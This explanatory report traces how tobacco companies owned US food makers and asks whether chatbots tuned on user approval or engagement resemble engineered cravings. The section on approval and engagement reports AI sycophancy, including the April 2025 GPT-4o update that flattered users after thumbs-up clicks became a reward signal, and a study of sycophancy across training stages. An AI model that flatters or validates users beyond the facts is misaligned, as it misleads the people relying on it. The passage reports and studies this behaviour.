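# Lessons from Tobacco-Owned Food Companies for Chatbots Trained on Engagement or Approval

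## What links cigarettes, processed food and chatbots?

From 1985 to 2007, tobacco companies owned some of the largest food manufacturers in the United States. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, held General Foods and Kraft, and R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, held Nabisco. Lawsuits later put the companies' internal papers in a public archive, and health researchers have used them to argue that the owners applied cigarette research to food. More recent work examines whether developers of chatbots (programs such as ChatGPT, which converse in ordinary language) risk something similar when they tune their products to users' approval or to the time users spend. Nobody alleges that a tobacco company passed techniques to an AI company. Chatbots are linked to cigarettes and processed food only by similarity, not by ownership, and that similarity needs its own evidence.

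### Who owned what

The tobacco companies bought their way into food within a few years and took much longer to leave.

- 1985: R.J. Reynolds merges with Nabisco, the maker of Ritz crackers and Oreo cookies, to form RJR Nabisco. Philip Morris buys General Foods, whose brands include Jell-O and Maxwell House coffee.
- 1988: Philip Morris buys Kraft, for $12.9 billion according to the trade news site Just Food, and goes on to combine it with General Foods.
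- 1999: RJR Nabisco breaks up, and Reynolds's hold on Nabisco ends.
- 2000: Kraft, still under Philip Morris, takes over Nabisco.
- 2001: Kraft becomes a publicly traded company, as the Associated Press (2007) noted, with Philip Morris as its majority owner.
- 2007: On 30 March Altria (2007), as Philip Morris's parent company had renamed itself, announces that it has distributed its remaining stake in Kraft, about 88.9% of the shares, to its own shareholders.

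The merged Kraft General Foods was the largest food company in North America, according to Colliver's *How Big Tobacco Helped Shape the Design of Ultra-Processed Foods*, an article from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which houses the archive. Philip Morris expected "technical synergies" from the purchase, since packaging that keeps a product stable on the shelf, or a way of managing how a flavour comes across, could be used for both cigarettes and food. Colliver attributes the company's exit from food to lawsuits and regulatory pressure on tobacco, while the Associated Press reported Altria's stated reason as being that independence would help Kraft make acquisitions. The foods stayed on sale under their new owners.

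### Two ways to classify food

Laura Schmidt, a professor of medicine at UCSF, says American production of ultra-processed food really grew in the 1980s (Michigan Public, 2026). Manufacturers make ultra-processed food from refined ingredients and additives that home cooks rarely use. Hyper-palatable food contains combinations of fat, sugar, carbohydrate and sodium that pass set thresholds.

"Ultra-processed" refers to how a food is made and "hyper-palatable" to what it contains, so a food can be one without being the other. A rich home-made shortbread may well be hyper-palatable without any industrial processing, and a diet soft drink is ultra-processed but has almost no fat, sugar or salt. The two categories overlap a good deal. *Nutrients or processing?* examined 2,665 items from a British dietary survey and found that 46.8% were hyper-palatable, and that about four-fifths of those were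 also ultra-processed.

The word "hyper-palatable" can mislead, because the thresholds measure a food's composition, not how much people enjoy it. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* makes the stronger criticism that the idea is circular, because researchers identify nutrient combinations associated with overeating and then explain the overeating by calling these foods excessively palatable.

### Reinforcement, wanting and liking

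In reinforcement, a reward makes the behaviour that preceded it more likely to recur. An office worker who feels better after eating a chocolate bar from a vending machine one afternoon is a little more likely to go back to the machine the next.

In this report, craving means wanting a product, which is different from liking it. Craving can grow even when enjoyment does not. Someone halfway through a large bag of crisps may notice that they barely enjoy the taste any more and still keep eating. It is just as common to like something without craving it. A person can love oysters, eat them twice a year and never think about them in between.

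Much of the evidence for the distinction between wanting and liking comes from research on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that scientists long thought was the source of pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews three decades of this evidence. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key reward areas of the brain never ate or drank on their own, but they showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

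Reinforcement can occur without any pleasure that the person can report. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless but still pressed the cocaine button more often. Asking people whether they enjoy a product, or even whether they are seeking it out, is therefore a poor test of whether it is reinforcing.

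Robinson and Berridge theorise that repeated, intermittent drug use makes some people's dopamine systems lastingly over-reactive to reminders of the drug, so that they want it more but like it the same or less. By their figures, only 25–40% of people who try even heroin become addicted. Other researchers consider the distress of withdrawal central to addiction instead. On either view, dependence is a more serious condition than an occasional craving. It means continued use that a person finds hard to control or stop despite harm or a wish to cut down.

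All of this began with drugs, and whether it applies to food is less settled. *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* presents the hypothesis that moderate to high combinations of fat, sugar, carbohydrate and sodium make a food more reinforcing, so people want it more. The paper treats wanting a food as distinct from liking it.

### How developers make a chatbot

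A chatbot runs on a language model, a large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers turn such a network into a product.

In pre-training, developers feed the model an immense amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers whenever a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" contains a great deal of information but is not yet good at conversation, and it may respond to a question by generating more questions.

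The developer then fine-tunes the model by collecting prompts with good responses and training it to respond in the same way. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, people or existing models write these responses, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Preference training then adjusts the model towards answers that people rate more highly. Usually, raters choose between two answers to the same prompt. People cannot rate every answer, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Companies rarely rely on a single score. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things it considers. The weight given to each affects how the chatbot behaves.

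Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning, and during training the score reinforces the model's behaviour. It is a separate question whether the finished chatbot's answers reinforce anything in the user, such as the habit of opening the app when lonely.

After training a model, developers keep changing the product by revising the model's standing instructions, adding features such as memory of past conversations, and releasing updated models. Before a full release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives a candidate version to a small number of users and compares it with the existing one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The test does not alter the model, but it helps OpenAI decide which version to release to everyone. A company that keeps choosing the version that users rate higher or use more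 can end up with a model that has a trait none of its engineers set out to train.

### Approval, engagement and sycophancy

Such a test uses two kinds of measurement. Approval signals are judgements by users or paid raters, such as a thumbs up, a star rating or a choice between two answers. Engagement signals measure behaviour, such as messages sent, minutes spent or a return the next day. A cook who asks how many grams are in a cup of flour, gets the answer in ten seconds and clicks the thumbs up has shown approval but hardly any engagement. Someone who argues with a chatbot until two in the morning may spend hours on it without giving a favourable rating.

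Companies do not all follow the same signals. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It added that it does pay attention to whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. But return visits are still an engagement metric, and the count is the same whether people come back because ChatGPT is useful or out of habit.

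Approval and engagement correspond only loosely to liking and wanting. A thumbs up is a quick verdict on one answer, and people may open a chatbot every morning simply because their job requires it. Neither signal measures whether the user is better off a month later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this last point by noting that a person can enjoy snacking in front of social media while knowing that it does no good, or enjoy smoking and despise the habit. They argue that developers should offer at least one mode optimised for long-term well-being, because what someone wants to hear about a marriage or a career often differs from what would serve that person best.

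These authors worry most about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests support. It ranges from dropping a correct answer when the user objects to endorsing a reckless plan. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it within days. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, which OpenAI judged had probably made the problem worse. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test had seemed to like it.

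Preference training is often blamed for sycophancy, but it may not be the main source. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three different tests. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Its effect varied by test even within one model, Tülu 3. On a test of opinions, the model sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time after pre-training, 85% after fine-tuning and 92% after preference training. But on a test in which users pushed back against correct answers, preference training reduced how often it gave in from 51% to 45%. These are small research models, and none of them learned from the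 clicks of ChatGPT's users, so the finding does not rule out the signal that OpenAI added in 2025 as a cause of sycophancy. It does mean we can't safely assume that a flattering chatbot learned to flatter from its users' ratings.

### Three claims

Public discussion of tobacco and food tends to run several assertions together. Nicholas Chartres, one of the authors of a group of papers published in June 2026, told reporters that ultra-processed foods are associated with chronic disease, have addictive characteristics, and were the intentional work of tobacco and food companies, all in a single sentence that Michigan Public carried. Add chatbots and there is more still to untangle. The comparison involves three claims:

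- The transfer claim: tobacco companies passed techniques for designing and selling cigarettes to the food companies they owned.
- The craving claim: the products that resulted create craving in the people who eat them, over and above being tasty, cheap and easy to find.
- The likeness claim: chatbots that developers tune on approval or engagement resemble those products in the respects that matter.

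Company memos can establish whether food designers borrowed from the cigarette business, as Colliver reports they did for the boxed children's meal Lunchables, but finding out what the food does to people takes studies of eating. Experts disagree about those effects. Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026), in a review in *The Milbank Quarterly*, describe both cigarettes and ultra-processed foods as delivery systems that companies engineered for maximum reinforcement, and they want regulators to treat such foods as addictive substances. *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* rates the evidence that hyper-palatable foods drive people to eat beyond their needs as reasonably secure, but the claim that these foods meet the criteria for addictive substances as contested.

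The craving claim could be true even if the transfer claim were false, because companies with no tobacco parent also sold hyper-palatable food. A study led by Tera Fazzino, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, found that tobacco-owned brands were more likely than others to sell certain kinds of hyper-palatable food between 1988 and 2001. Mikhail (2023) reports in *Why are Teddy Grahams, Lunchables, and Jell-O so addictive?* that Fazzino does not presume from this that the companies did it intentionally.

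The likeness claim does not depend on the transfer claim, because two products can work alike without any technique passing from one industry to the other. It depends more on the craving claim. If processed food turned out to be merely pleasant and convenient, it would be a weak warning about chatbots, and only cigarettes would be left as a comparison. The likeness claim also covers both how products are selected and how they affect people, and one likeness could hold without the other. A developer might select versions of a chatbot by what keeps customers coming back, much as a manufacturer selects recipes, and still produce something that people can easily stop using.

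## What did tobacco companies carry over into food?

The claim that tobacco companies carried methods over into food rests mainly on memos, speeches and market research from the lawsuit archive. These documents are good evidence of what executives wanted and which scientists they brought together, but weaker evidence of what reached the supermarket, because companies never carry out many of their plans.

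The most detailed study, *Tobacco Industry Contributions to the Development of Ultraprocessed Food* (Schmidt, 2026), uses previously undisclosed company documents to trace the development of Lunchables, which hold crackers, cheese and processed meat in separate compartments. Schmidt argues that Philip Morris applied two methods from the cigarette business: using research on consumers' desires to design a product, and altering a product so that worried customers would keep buying it.

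### Technical synergies

In 1989, Philip Morris chairman Hamish Maxwell told investors that cigarettes, beer and bologna were fundamentally the same business, according to Dinerstein's *When Preservation Becomes Persuasion*. All three were cheap packaged goods made from farm products, and they sold to a mass market and held up well in recessions. These similarities gave Philip Morris a general reason to own food companies.

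Schmidt claims more specifically that the hope of technical synergies was a key reason for the purchases. Nautilus' *How Big Tobacco Marketing Made It into Our Lunch Boxes* (2026) describes a Technical Synergies Committee that brought together product developers from the tobacco, alcohol and food subsidiaries. The committee presented Lunchables as a model of what the company could expect from shared research and development.

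It is less clear that Philip Morris planned this from the start. *Transferring Racial/Ethnic Marketing Strategies From Tobacco to Food Corporations* (Nguyen, Glantz and colleagues, 2020) found that in 1985 the company assured General Foods' executives and shareholders that it would not interfere in the business. Assurances to people who oppose a takeover are weak evidence of a company's plans. Philip Morris set up a "Corporate Synergy Project" in 1987, after General Foods' earnings had grown more slowly than it hoped, and the project was under way by the time it bought Kraft in 1988. William Farone, a former research director at Philip Morris who later testified against it, recalled that executives had discussed buying coffee and food companies from 1980 onwards. He believed they wanted control of a range of pleasurable drugs. The company's spokesman said it had bought food businesses to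 improve growth.

Some of the synergy was ordinary, and any company with several food brands might have achieved it without knowing anything about cigarettes. Philip Morris acquired the American rights to Capri Sun, a fruit drink, in 1991 and later put the drink's foil pouches into a Lunchables "Fun Pack". After buying a pudding business from Del Monte in 1995, it added Jell-O pudding. Both examples come from Schmidt's paper, in passages quoted in The Medical Republic's *The Marlboro Man eats Lunchables*.

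### Consumer-driven product development

Schmidt argues that the company decided what to make through consumer-driven product development. Researchers looked for desires that customers might not be able to put into words, and engineers then designed the product around those desires.

KQED's *Here's How Philip Morris Designed Lunchables to Hook Generations of Kids* reports that the company gave children 17 prototypes, watched what they did, and concluded that they badly wanted to be in charge of something. Colliver reports that memos from before the 1988 launch refer to children's wish for "control over their lunch" and to giving them "permission to play with their food". Unlike a ready-made sandwich, a tray of loose crackers, meat and cheese lets a child stack the pieces in any order or build a little animal out of them.

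Mothers usually did the buying, so the company studied them as well and found that many felt guilty about giving a child a packaged meal. It put clear windows in the box because mothers felt better about food they could see. A bright yellow band made the package look like a present. Familiar brand names on the meat (Oscar Mayer) and the cheese (Kraft) also helped.

All this is good evidence that the company designed Lunchables around what it had learned about children and their mothers, but weaker evidence that it learned to do so from selling cigarettes. Philip Morris inherited the product from General Foods, which was already developing it in 1985, so Philip Morris could have shaped Lunchables over the three years before the launch but did not come up with the idea. The most explicit statement about applying tobacco methods to food comes from Geoffrey Bible, a tobacco executive who had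 moved to Kraft General Foods. He told a research symposium that ways of testing what customers need "might well apply" to both cigarettes and food. But he was speaking in 1990, two years after Lunchables went on sale, and he was describing what might work, not what the company had done.

Schmidt also points to a similarity in the research. Philip Morris had designed low-nicotine cigarettes for smokers who wanted to "get the guilt out of the product", and it then designed a lunch for mothers who felt guilty about lunch. She told KQED that although every packaged-food company now does this kind of research, the tobacco industry shaped the practice and the thinking behind it. A study of one brand can't show that, because it would require comparing Philip Morris with food companies that had no tobacco parent in the same years.

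### From filtered cigarettes to low-fat ham

In the 1950s Philip Morris introduced filtered Marlboros for smokers who had begun to worry about their health. Changing a product so that worried customers keep buying it is called reformulation. Schmidt argues that the company repeated this strategy in the 1990s with Low-Fat Lunchables, when parents were becoming anxious about fat and childhood obesity.

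The first problem was removing fat from the meat in Lunchables. The synergies committee reported that supercritical carbon dioxide, which can extract nicotine from tobacco, could also remove the fat. Carbon dioxide becomes supercritical under enough heat and pressure, and it then spreads through a solid like a gas but dissolves substances like a liquid.

KQED describes this as technology that Philip Morris had developed for cigarettes, but the know-how came from decaffeinating coffee before it was applied to tobacco and then, by Schmidt's account, to meat. In 2006, Patricia Callahan, Jeremy Manier and Delroy Alexander of the Chicago Tribune reported from the tobacco documents that scientists from the Maxwell House coffee division had used their decaffeination experience in the mid-1980s to help Philip Morris extract nicotine from tobacco. The scientists made test batches of low-nicotine cigarettes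 in coffee laboratories in New York and Germany. Philip Morris eventually built its own extraction plant, test-marketed the cigarette and dropped it.

The second problem was taste. Low-fat meat and cheese were bland, and the artificial fats the developers added did not taste good enough. The developers turned to tobacco scientists from Philip Morris's research centre in Germany, who studied how the brain responds to nicotine and flavour. These scientists had worked out which additives could replace the flavour lost along with the nicotine. To test the food, the company used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

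The Tribune's reporters had already found much of this contact in their own reading of the archive. Their account centres on Frank Gullotta, who supervised brain tests at the German laboratory. In a 1990 memo about his EEG research on nicotine, Gullotta and his colleagues mentioned that Kraft was interested in using brain responses to understand differences in flavour. The following year he visited Kraft scientists in Glenview, Illinois, to discuss how to study nerve impulses in rats or people. He also lectured at General Foods' coffee division on how the brain processes flavour, and in 1992 he listed himself as a consultant to Kraft.

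Much less is known about what came of the advice. A 1997 planning memo proposed investing in brain scans. Another, from 1998, suggested that Kraft, Philip Morris and Miller Brewing work together on food and drink that would affect people's mood or sense of fullness. The reporters could not tell whether anyone acted on that suggestion. Kraft told the Tribune that it did not conduct or fund research aimed at making people dependent on its products or less able to control their eating. It would not say whether it had studied the parts of the brain involved in addiction or hunger, or whether the cigarette scientists had influenced its food.

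Schmidt goes further in NPR's *Big tobacco hooked us on ultra-processed foods*, saying that the technology for optimising nicotine's addictive properties with sugar and flavourings was used to develop ultra-processed food. The memos do support the claim that the companies shared flavour research. But a food scientist who restores the taste of low-fat ham is not necessarily trying to make it addictive, and the known papers don't show that Kraft used the EEG tests for that purpose.

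### Children's drinks

R.J. Reynolds was looking for other uses for its flavours more than twenty years before it merged with Nabisco. *Tobacco industry involvement in children's sugary drinks market* (Nguyen, Glantz and colleagues, 2019) quotes a Reynolds research manager who wrote in 1962 that the company was "in the flavour business" and that many tobacco flavourings would be useful in food and drink. In 1963 Reynolds bought the maker of Hawaiian Punch, then a cocktail mixer for adults that came in two flavours.

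Reynolds turned Hawaiian Punch into a children's drink. Between 1966 and 1977 it ran at least 34 market research studies with children and housewives. When it tested an apple flavour, the housewives preferred an amber drink and the children a red one, and the researchers recommended dropping the amber. The range grew to at least 16 flavours. In 1983 Reynolds brought out the first juice box sold across the United States, a small carton with its own straw, and the head of its food subsidiary credited the packaging with most of a 34% rise in the brand's sales. A 1985 report on the flavour laboratory describes the ideal drink as one that would "leave people wanting more". That sounds like an aim to create craving, but any drinks company might say the same about a product it hopes people will buy again.

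Philip Morris acquired the powdered drink Kool-Aid when it bought General Foods. Executives decided to concentrate on children, and for 1986–87 the company cut the brand's media spending aimed at mothers from $20.1 million to $10.7 million and raised spending aimed at children from $2.8 million to $6 million. It went on to add about 36 flavours that it had tested on children. It also ran the Wacky Warehouse, which let children exchange Kool-Aid purchases for gifts. The director of the beverage division called it "our version of the Marlboro Country Store", a cigarette loyalty programme that began in 1972. The director's comparison is better evidence of borrowing than a resemblance that researchers noticed decades later.

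Reynolds did not introduce the idea of selling punch with a cartoon. Punchy, the Hawaiian Punch mascot, first appeared in 1962, shortly before Reynolds bought the brand. Reynolds then spread the character across television, comics, toys and school book covers, long before its cartoon character Joe Camel became a scandal. Schmidt says in The Examination's *A researcher explains how Big Tobacco engineered Lunchables to target kids* (2026) that winning children's loyalty early, as with Joe Camel, was a central part of the tobacco business that passed to food in the 1980s and 1990s. But if the Punchy and Joe Camel campaigns are connected at all, Reynolds may have applied what it learned from marketing punch to marketing cigarettes.

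### Marketing to racial and ethnic minorities

The clearest evidence of transfer is in advertising. Before Philip Morris took it over, General Foods mostly marketed to everybody at once and regarded targeting particular groups "largely as an inconvenience". Kraft had no department for marketing to minorities. Philip Morris had marketed to minorities for decades by advertising in Black and Hispanic media, sponsoring festivals and donating to community organisations.

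Nguyen and colleagues' 2020 study describes how people and contracts carried this experience from tobacco to food. In 1987 Philip Morris replaced General Foods' chief executive and most of its corporate staff with tobacco executives. General Foods began using supermarket scanners to gather data on 199 million people, which let it sort customers by race and ethnicity. The tobacco business told a consulting firm that ran its minority events to share what it knew about cigarette marketing with the food company. By 1989 Kraft General Foods had joined the tobacco company's contracts with Black and Hispanic media and was getting the discounts that came with them.

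Kraft General Foods sponsored 219 minority events between 1989 and 1999, many of them together with Philip Morris's tobacco and alcohol businesses. It hired advertising agencies that specialised in Black and Hispanic customers, and in 1998 it launched Mandarina Tangerine, a Kool-Aid flavour for Hispanic buyers, in bilingual packaging. Executives also considered promoting Tang, Miller beer and Marlboro side by side at Hispanic festivals and football matches, but dropped the idea because they feared how consumers would react.

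General Foods might eventually have learned to do this without Philip Morris. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, which no tobacco company owned, had already moved away from marketing the same way to everyone. But the documents establish how General Foods did learn it. They are about how the company sold its food and have little bearing on whether the food itself was hard to stop eating.

### Expansion abroad

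Fazzino and her colleagues studied what the tobacco companies did outside the United States. Health Policy Watch reports that they examined more than 100 industry documents and found that the companies had built food businesses worth billions of dollars on top of their existing tobacco operations.

*US tobacco firms used cigarette-selling tactics to globally market ultraprocessed foods* (Lynch, 2026) describes how tobacco companies bought local companies for their infrastructure, then coordinated the distribution and sale of tobacco and food. Philip Morris had leading positions in many Canadian food categories by the late 1980s and also expanded in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Reynolds concentrated on Mexico and Central and South America. Fazzino says Philip Morris's food sales roughly matched its tobacco sales for a substantial period, while food made up closer to 30% of Reynolds's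 business.

Her team also found similarities between the companies' cigarettes and foods. Tobacco companies had sold longer cigarettes as "king-size", and they later sold king-size drinks and cookies. They had promoted low-tar cigarettes as keeping their full flavour, and later promoted "light" foods the same way. Fazzino told NPR that the light foods were expressly meant to keep customers who might otherwise give up products such as cheese, which fits what Schmidt found with Low-Fat Lunchables. King-size cookies are weaker evidence, because a snack company could easily think of selling a bigger packet without experience in cigarettes. Fazzino thinks other food companies probably watched these strategies and copied them. That is plausible, but the tobacco companies' documents can't show what their competitors were thinking.

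### Limits of the documents

Most of these papers survive because people sued tobacco companies over smoking. Documents linking food to cigarettes were therefore more likely to end up in the archive than the everyday work of a food laboratory that never contacted Philip Morris, so the archive may exaggerate how much the tobacco side mattered. The later years are also less well documented. The Tribune noted in 2006 that Philip Morris had released few documents since 2001, though it owned Kraft until 2007.

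Researchers then make their own selection. Nguyen and colleagues' searches for the study of minority marketing returned more than 40,000 documents, of which they analysed about 5,000 and identified 79 as the most relevant. They followed up names and events from one document to the next and checked their findings against trade publications and other sources. This is a standard way to reconstruct events from an archive. It is good at finding connections between tobacco and food, but it can't show what proportion of the food company's decisions those connections affected.

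The studies are also not fully independent of one another, because Schmidt wrote the Lunchables paper and co-wrote both studies led by Nguyen. Of the research described here, only Fazzino's work and the Tribune's reporting came from other teams. Schmidt also has a possible conflict of interest, which she discloses: she is an expert witness for plaintiffs in litigation against manufacturers over infant formula and necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease. That litigation is not about Lunchables, and she had no grant or contract funding for the paper. The Lunchables paper appeared in a group of articles with an openly political purpose. The publisher's announcement, APHA's *New Research in the American Journal of Public Health Links Ultra-Processed Food*, calls for government intervention and legal accountability.

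Chuck Dinerstein, a physician at the American Council on Science and Health, reads Schmidt's evidence differently. He argues that the notorious tobacco papers showed companies hiding the harm their products did, whereas the Lunchables papers show a company finding out what people want and selling it to them. He also thinks critics underestimate how hard it is to preserve food. Food loses much of its freshness and texture on its way through a factory, a warehouse and a school locker, so manufacturers use salt, sugar, fat and flavourings to compensate.

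Food science had its own ways of optimising flavour. At the US Army's laboratory in Natick, Massachusetts, where researchers needed soldiers to eat enough of their rations, Howard Moskowitz measured how much people liked food as he varied ingredients such as sugar and salt. Liking rose as he added more, reached a peak called the "bliss point", and then fell as the food became sickly or too salty. If most people like a drink best at, say, 10% sugar, a version with 14% will do worse in a taste test. The bliss point measures liking rather than craving, and finding it takes no knowledge of nicotine. Its origins in military research are evidence against the idea that food companies needed tobacco scientists to teach them how to optimise flavour, but are consistent with the narrower finding that Kraft consulted some.

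The food industry has mostly responded by describing its current products and practices. Kraft Heinz, which now owns Lunchables, said that it has not been affiliated with Philip Morris since 2007 and that its products include affordable options with more protein and whole grains, less sugar and sodium, and no artificial dyes. Schmidt replies that the toy-like design is still central to the brand and that reformulating is itself part of what the company inherited. The Consumer Brands Association, which represents packaged-food makers, told NPR that its members follow Food and Drug Administration safety standards and nutrition policy and provide safe, affordable and convenient products. In these statements, neither Kraft Heinz nor the association disputed Schmidt's account of the 1980s and 1990s. Altria and Reynolds did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

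## Did tobacco ownership make food harder to stop eating?

The company papers can't establish whether tobacco-owned food differed from other companies', or whether people crave it. The evidence on ingredients covers tobacco-owned brands specifically, but it doesn't show that the owners changed any recipes. The evidence on craving comes almost entirely from present-day food, regardless of who makes it.

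### The thresholds for hyper-palatable food

A food counts as hyper-palatable if it passes any one of three tests, which Fazzino and other researchers published in 2019. *Hyperpalatable Foods Consumption in a Representative Sample of the General Population* sets them out with examples:

- Fat and sodium: more than 25% of calories come from fat, and sodium makes up at least 0.30% of the food's weight. Bacon, hot dogs and pizza are typical.
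- Fat and sugar: more than 20% of calories come from fat and more than 20% from sugar, as in cake and ice cream.
- Carbohydrate and sodium: more than 40% of calories come from carbohydrate, leaving out sugar and fibre, and sodium makes up at least 0.20% of the weight. This group includes bread, crackers and popcorn.

The tests apply only to solid food, so Kool-Aid and Hawaiian Punch can't be hyper-palatable, however sweet they are.

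A hypothetical 90 g sausage-and-cheese snack has 300 kcal, 18 g of fat and 700 mg of sodium. Fat supplies 9 kcal per gram, so it accounts for 162 kcal, or 54% of the total. Sodium makes up 0.78% of the snack's weight. Both figures are well over the limits, so the snack meets the fat-and-sodium test. Its maker could take it out of that group by cutting only the sodium, to just under 270 mg.

Fazzino's team drew the thresholds from earlier literature, not from watching people eat. According to *Are All Ultra-Processed Foods Created Equal?*, the researchers found three clusters among foods that other scientists had described as highly palatable, and they set each threshold near the lowest values in its cluster. The thresholds captured 70 of the 75 foods in that literature, and the team then applied them to 7,757 solid foods in a US government database. They exclude most fresh food, but by Fazzino's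 count 68% of the American food supply now qualifies, as reported in the KU Life Span Institute's *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors' food*. Because the label covers so much, including some ordinary bread, it is not much use for identifying the few products that people find unusually hard to stop eating.

### What the tobacco companies' brands contained

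In *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system* (2023), Fazzino, Jun and colleagues used these thresholds to compare foods by owner. They identified tobacco-owned brands from industry documents and took the foods' nutrient content from US Department of Agriculture data for 1988 to 2001. Their sample had 105 tobacco-owned foods and 587 others.

The tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely to meet the fat-and-sodium test and 80% more likely to meet the carbohydrate-and-sodium test. Chance alone would rarely produce such differences (p-values from 0.005 to 0.009). The researchers also looked at the fat-and-sugar group, but their main findings don't include it.

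The percentages are relative. If 40 in every 100 foods from other companies had met the fat-and-sodium test, about 52 in every 100 tobacco-owned foods would have. The 80% figure is larger but probably applies to fewer foods, because the carbohydrate-and-sodium combination is much rarer than the fat-and-sodium one.

By 2018, eleven years after Philip Morris gave up Kraft, both combinations were common whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand. More than 57% of foods met the fat-and-sodium test, and more than 17% met the carbohydrate-and-sodium test. Competitors may have copied the tobacco-owned brands, or the whole industry may have changed in the same way for other reasons.

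### Why ownership does not prove reformulation

Fortune (2023) reported the study's suggestion that the new owners may have reformulated their products. But tobacco-owned foods could differ from other companies' foods without anyone having changed a recipe. Philip Morris bought companies known for cheese and processed meat, and Reynolds merged with a maker of salted crackers. Cheese and sausage are high in fat and sodium, and crackers are high in starch and sodium, so many of the foods both companies acquired were probably already hyper-palatable.

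This is hard to rule out because the data begin in 1988, when tobacco companies had already owned General Foods and Nabisco for three years, so there are no earlier figures for those brands. *US Tobacco Companies & Hyper-Palatable Foods* adds that the study combined dissimilar databases, which makes comparison difficult.

Government advice was also changing food in those years. David Ludwig, an obesity researcher at Boston Children's Hospital, recalls in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* that in 1990 the US government asked industry to offer at least 5,000 processed products with less fat. Manufacturers replaced the fat with refined starch and sugar, and added flavourings and thickeners to compensate. This can't explain why tobacco-owned companies would differ from their competitors, unless they followed the advice more eagerly. But a change in recipes during the 1990s may have been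 unrelated to tobacco ownership.

Proving that tobacco ownership changed a cracker's recipe would require comparing the recipe before and after the takeover, and comparing it with a rival cracker whose maker kept the same owner. The Lunchables papers come closest to documenting a recipe change under tobacco ownership, but the change they describe in most detail removed fat.

Comparisons between countries don't settle the question either. *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* covered 17 countries and found that American foods were more likely to be hyper-palatable than those of most others, while Italian and German foods were much less likely. Tobacco companies could have caused this difference by changing the American diet, but differences in national taste would explain it equally well, and Philip Morris also sold food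 in Europe.

None of this measures how the food affected the people who ate it. If tobacco ownership had made food much harder to resist, Americans might have shifted their diets towards highly processed food. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* (Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, 2026) reports that such food's share of their diets stayed within a few per cent of its 1988 level until 2016, even as obesity rose steeply. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because people can eat more in total while the share stays the same.

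### Five parallels with cigarettes

In *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food*, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) make the fullest argument that processed food creates cravings the way cigarettes do. They start from the history of how manufacturers made cigarettes addictive and look for the same strategies in food: dose, speed of delivery, sensory engineering, ubiquity and deceptive reformulation. They call the paper a conceptual analysis, not a systematic review, so it does not weigh all the evidence on each point.

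A cigarette needs enough nicotine to reward the smoker but not so much that it causes nausea, and most are 1% to 2% nicotine by weight. Gearhardt and colleagues argue that food companies balance refined carbohydrate and fat in a similar way, though with more latitude, since people enjoy sugar at 10% in a soft drink and at 99% in a boiled sweet. Processing also produces concentrations that fresh food does not reach. Saltine crackers and pretzels are roughly 70% carbohydrate by weight and a banana is about 22%, but much of that difference is water, and dry rice has more carbohydrate than any of them. The argument about combinations is stronger, because whole foods seldom contain a lot of both carbohydrate and fat, while the foods that people most often describe as addictive (chocolate, ice cream, crisps and pizza) do.

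The authors support this with figures for dopamine, the brain chemical that has more to do with wanting than with liking:

| Reward | Dopamine level, as the paper gives it |
|---|---|
| Nicotine | about 150–250% above baseline |
| Sucrose (table sugar) | about 150% above baseline, in some studies up to 300% |
| Fat, by mouth | about 120–140% of baseline |
| Fat, straight into the stomach | 200% of baseline |
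| Fat and carbohydrate together | up to 300% above baseline |

The measurements come from laboratory animals, mainly rats. The paper says so for nicotine, but for sugar this is clear only from the titles in its reference list. The figures also mix two scales. A level that is 140% of baseline has risen by 40%, while a level 150% above baseline is two and a half times the baseline. The paper later compares "120% to 150%" for fat alone with 300% for fat and carbohydrate together. It appears to treat both as increases above baseline, so it is unclear how much the combination adds.

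A reward is more reinforcing when it reaches the brain quickly. The nicotine patch is good evidence for this. It often holds more nicotine than a cigarette but has very little potential for addiction, because it releases the drug slowly and has no flavour or ritual. Cigarette makers, by contrast, treated tobacco with ammonia, which is thought to help the lungs absorb nicotine. Gearhardt and colleagues say that food processing has a comparable effect when it removes fibre, protein and water and breaks down the structure of the grain. Manufacturers can also add enzymes that begin to break down the starch before the food is eaten.

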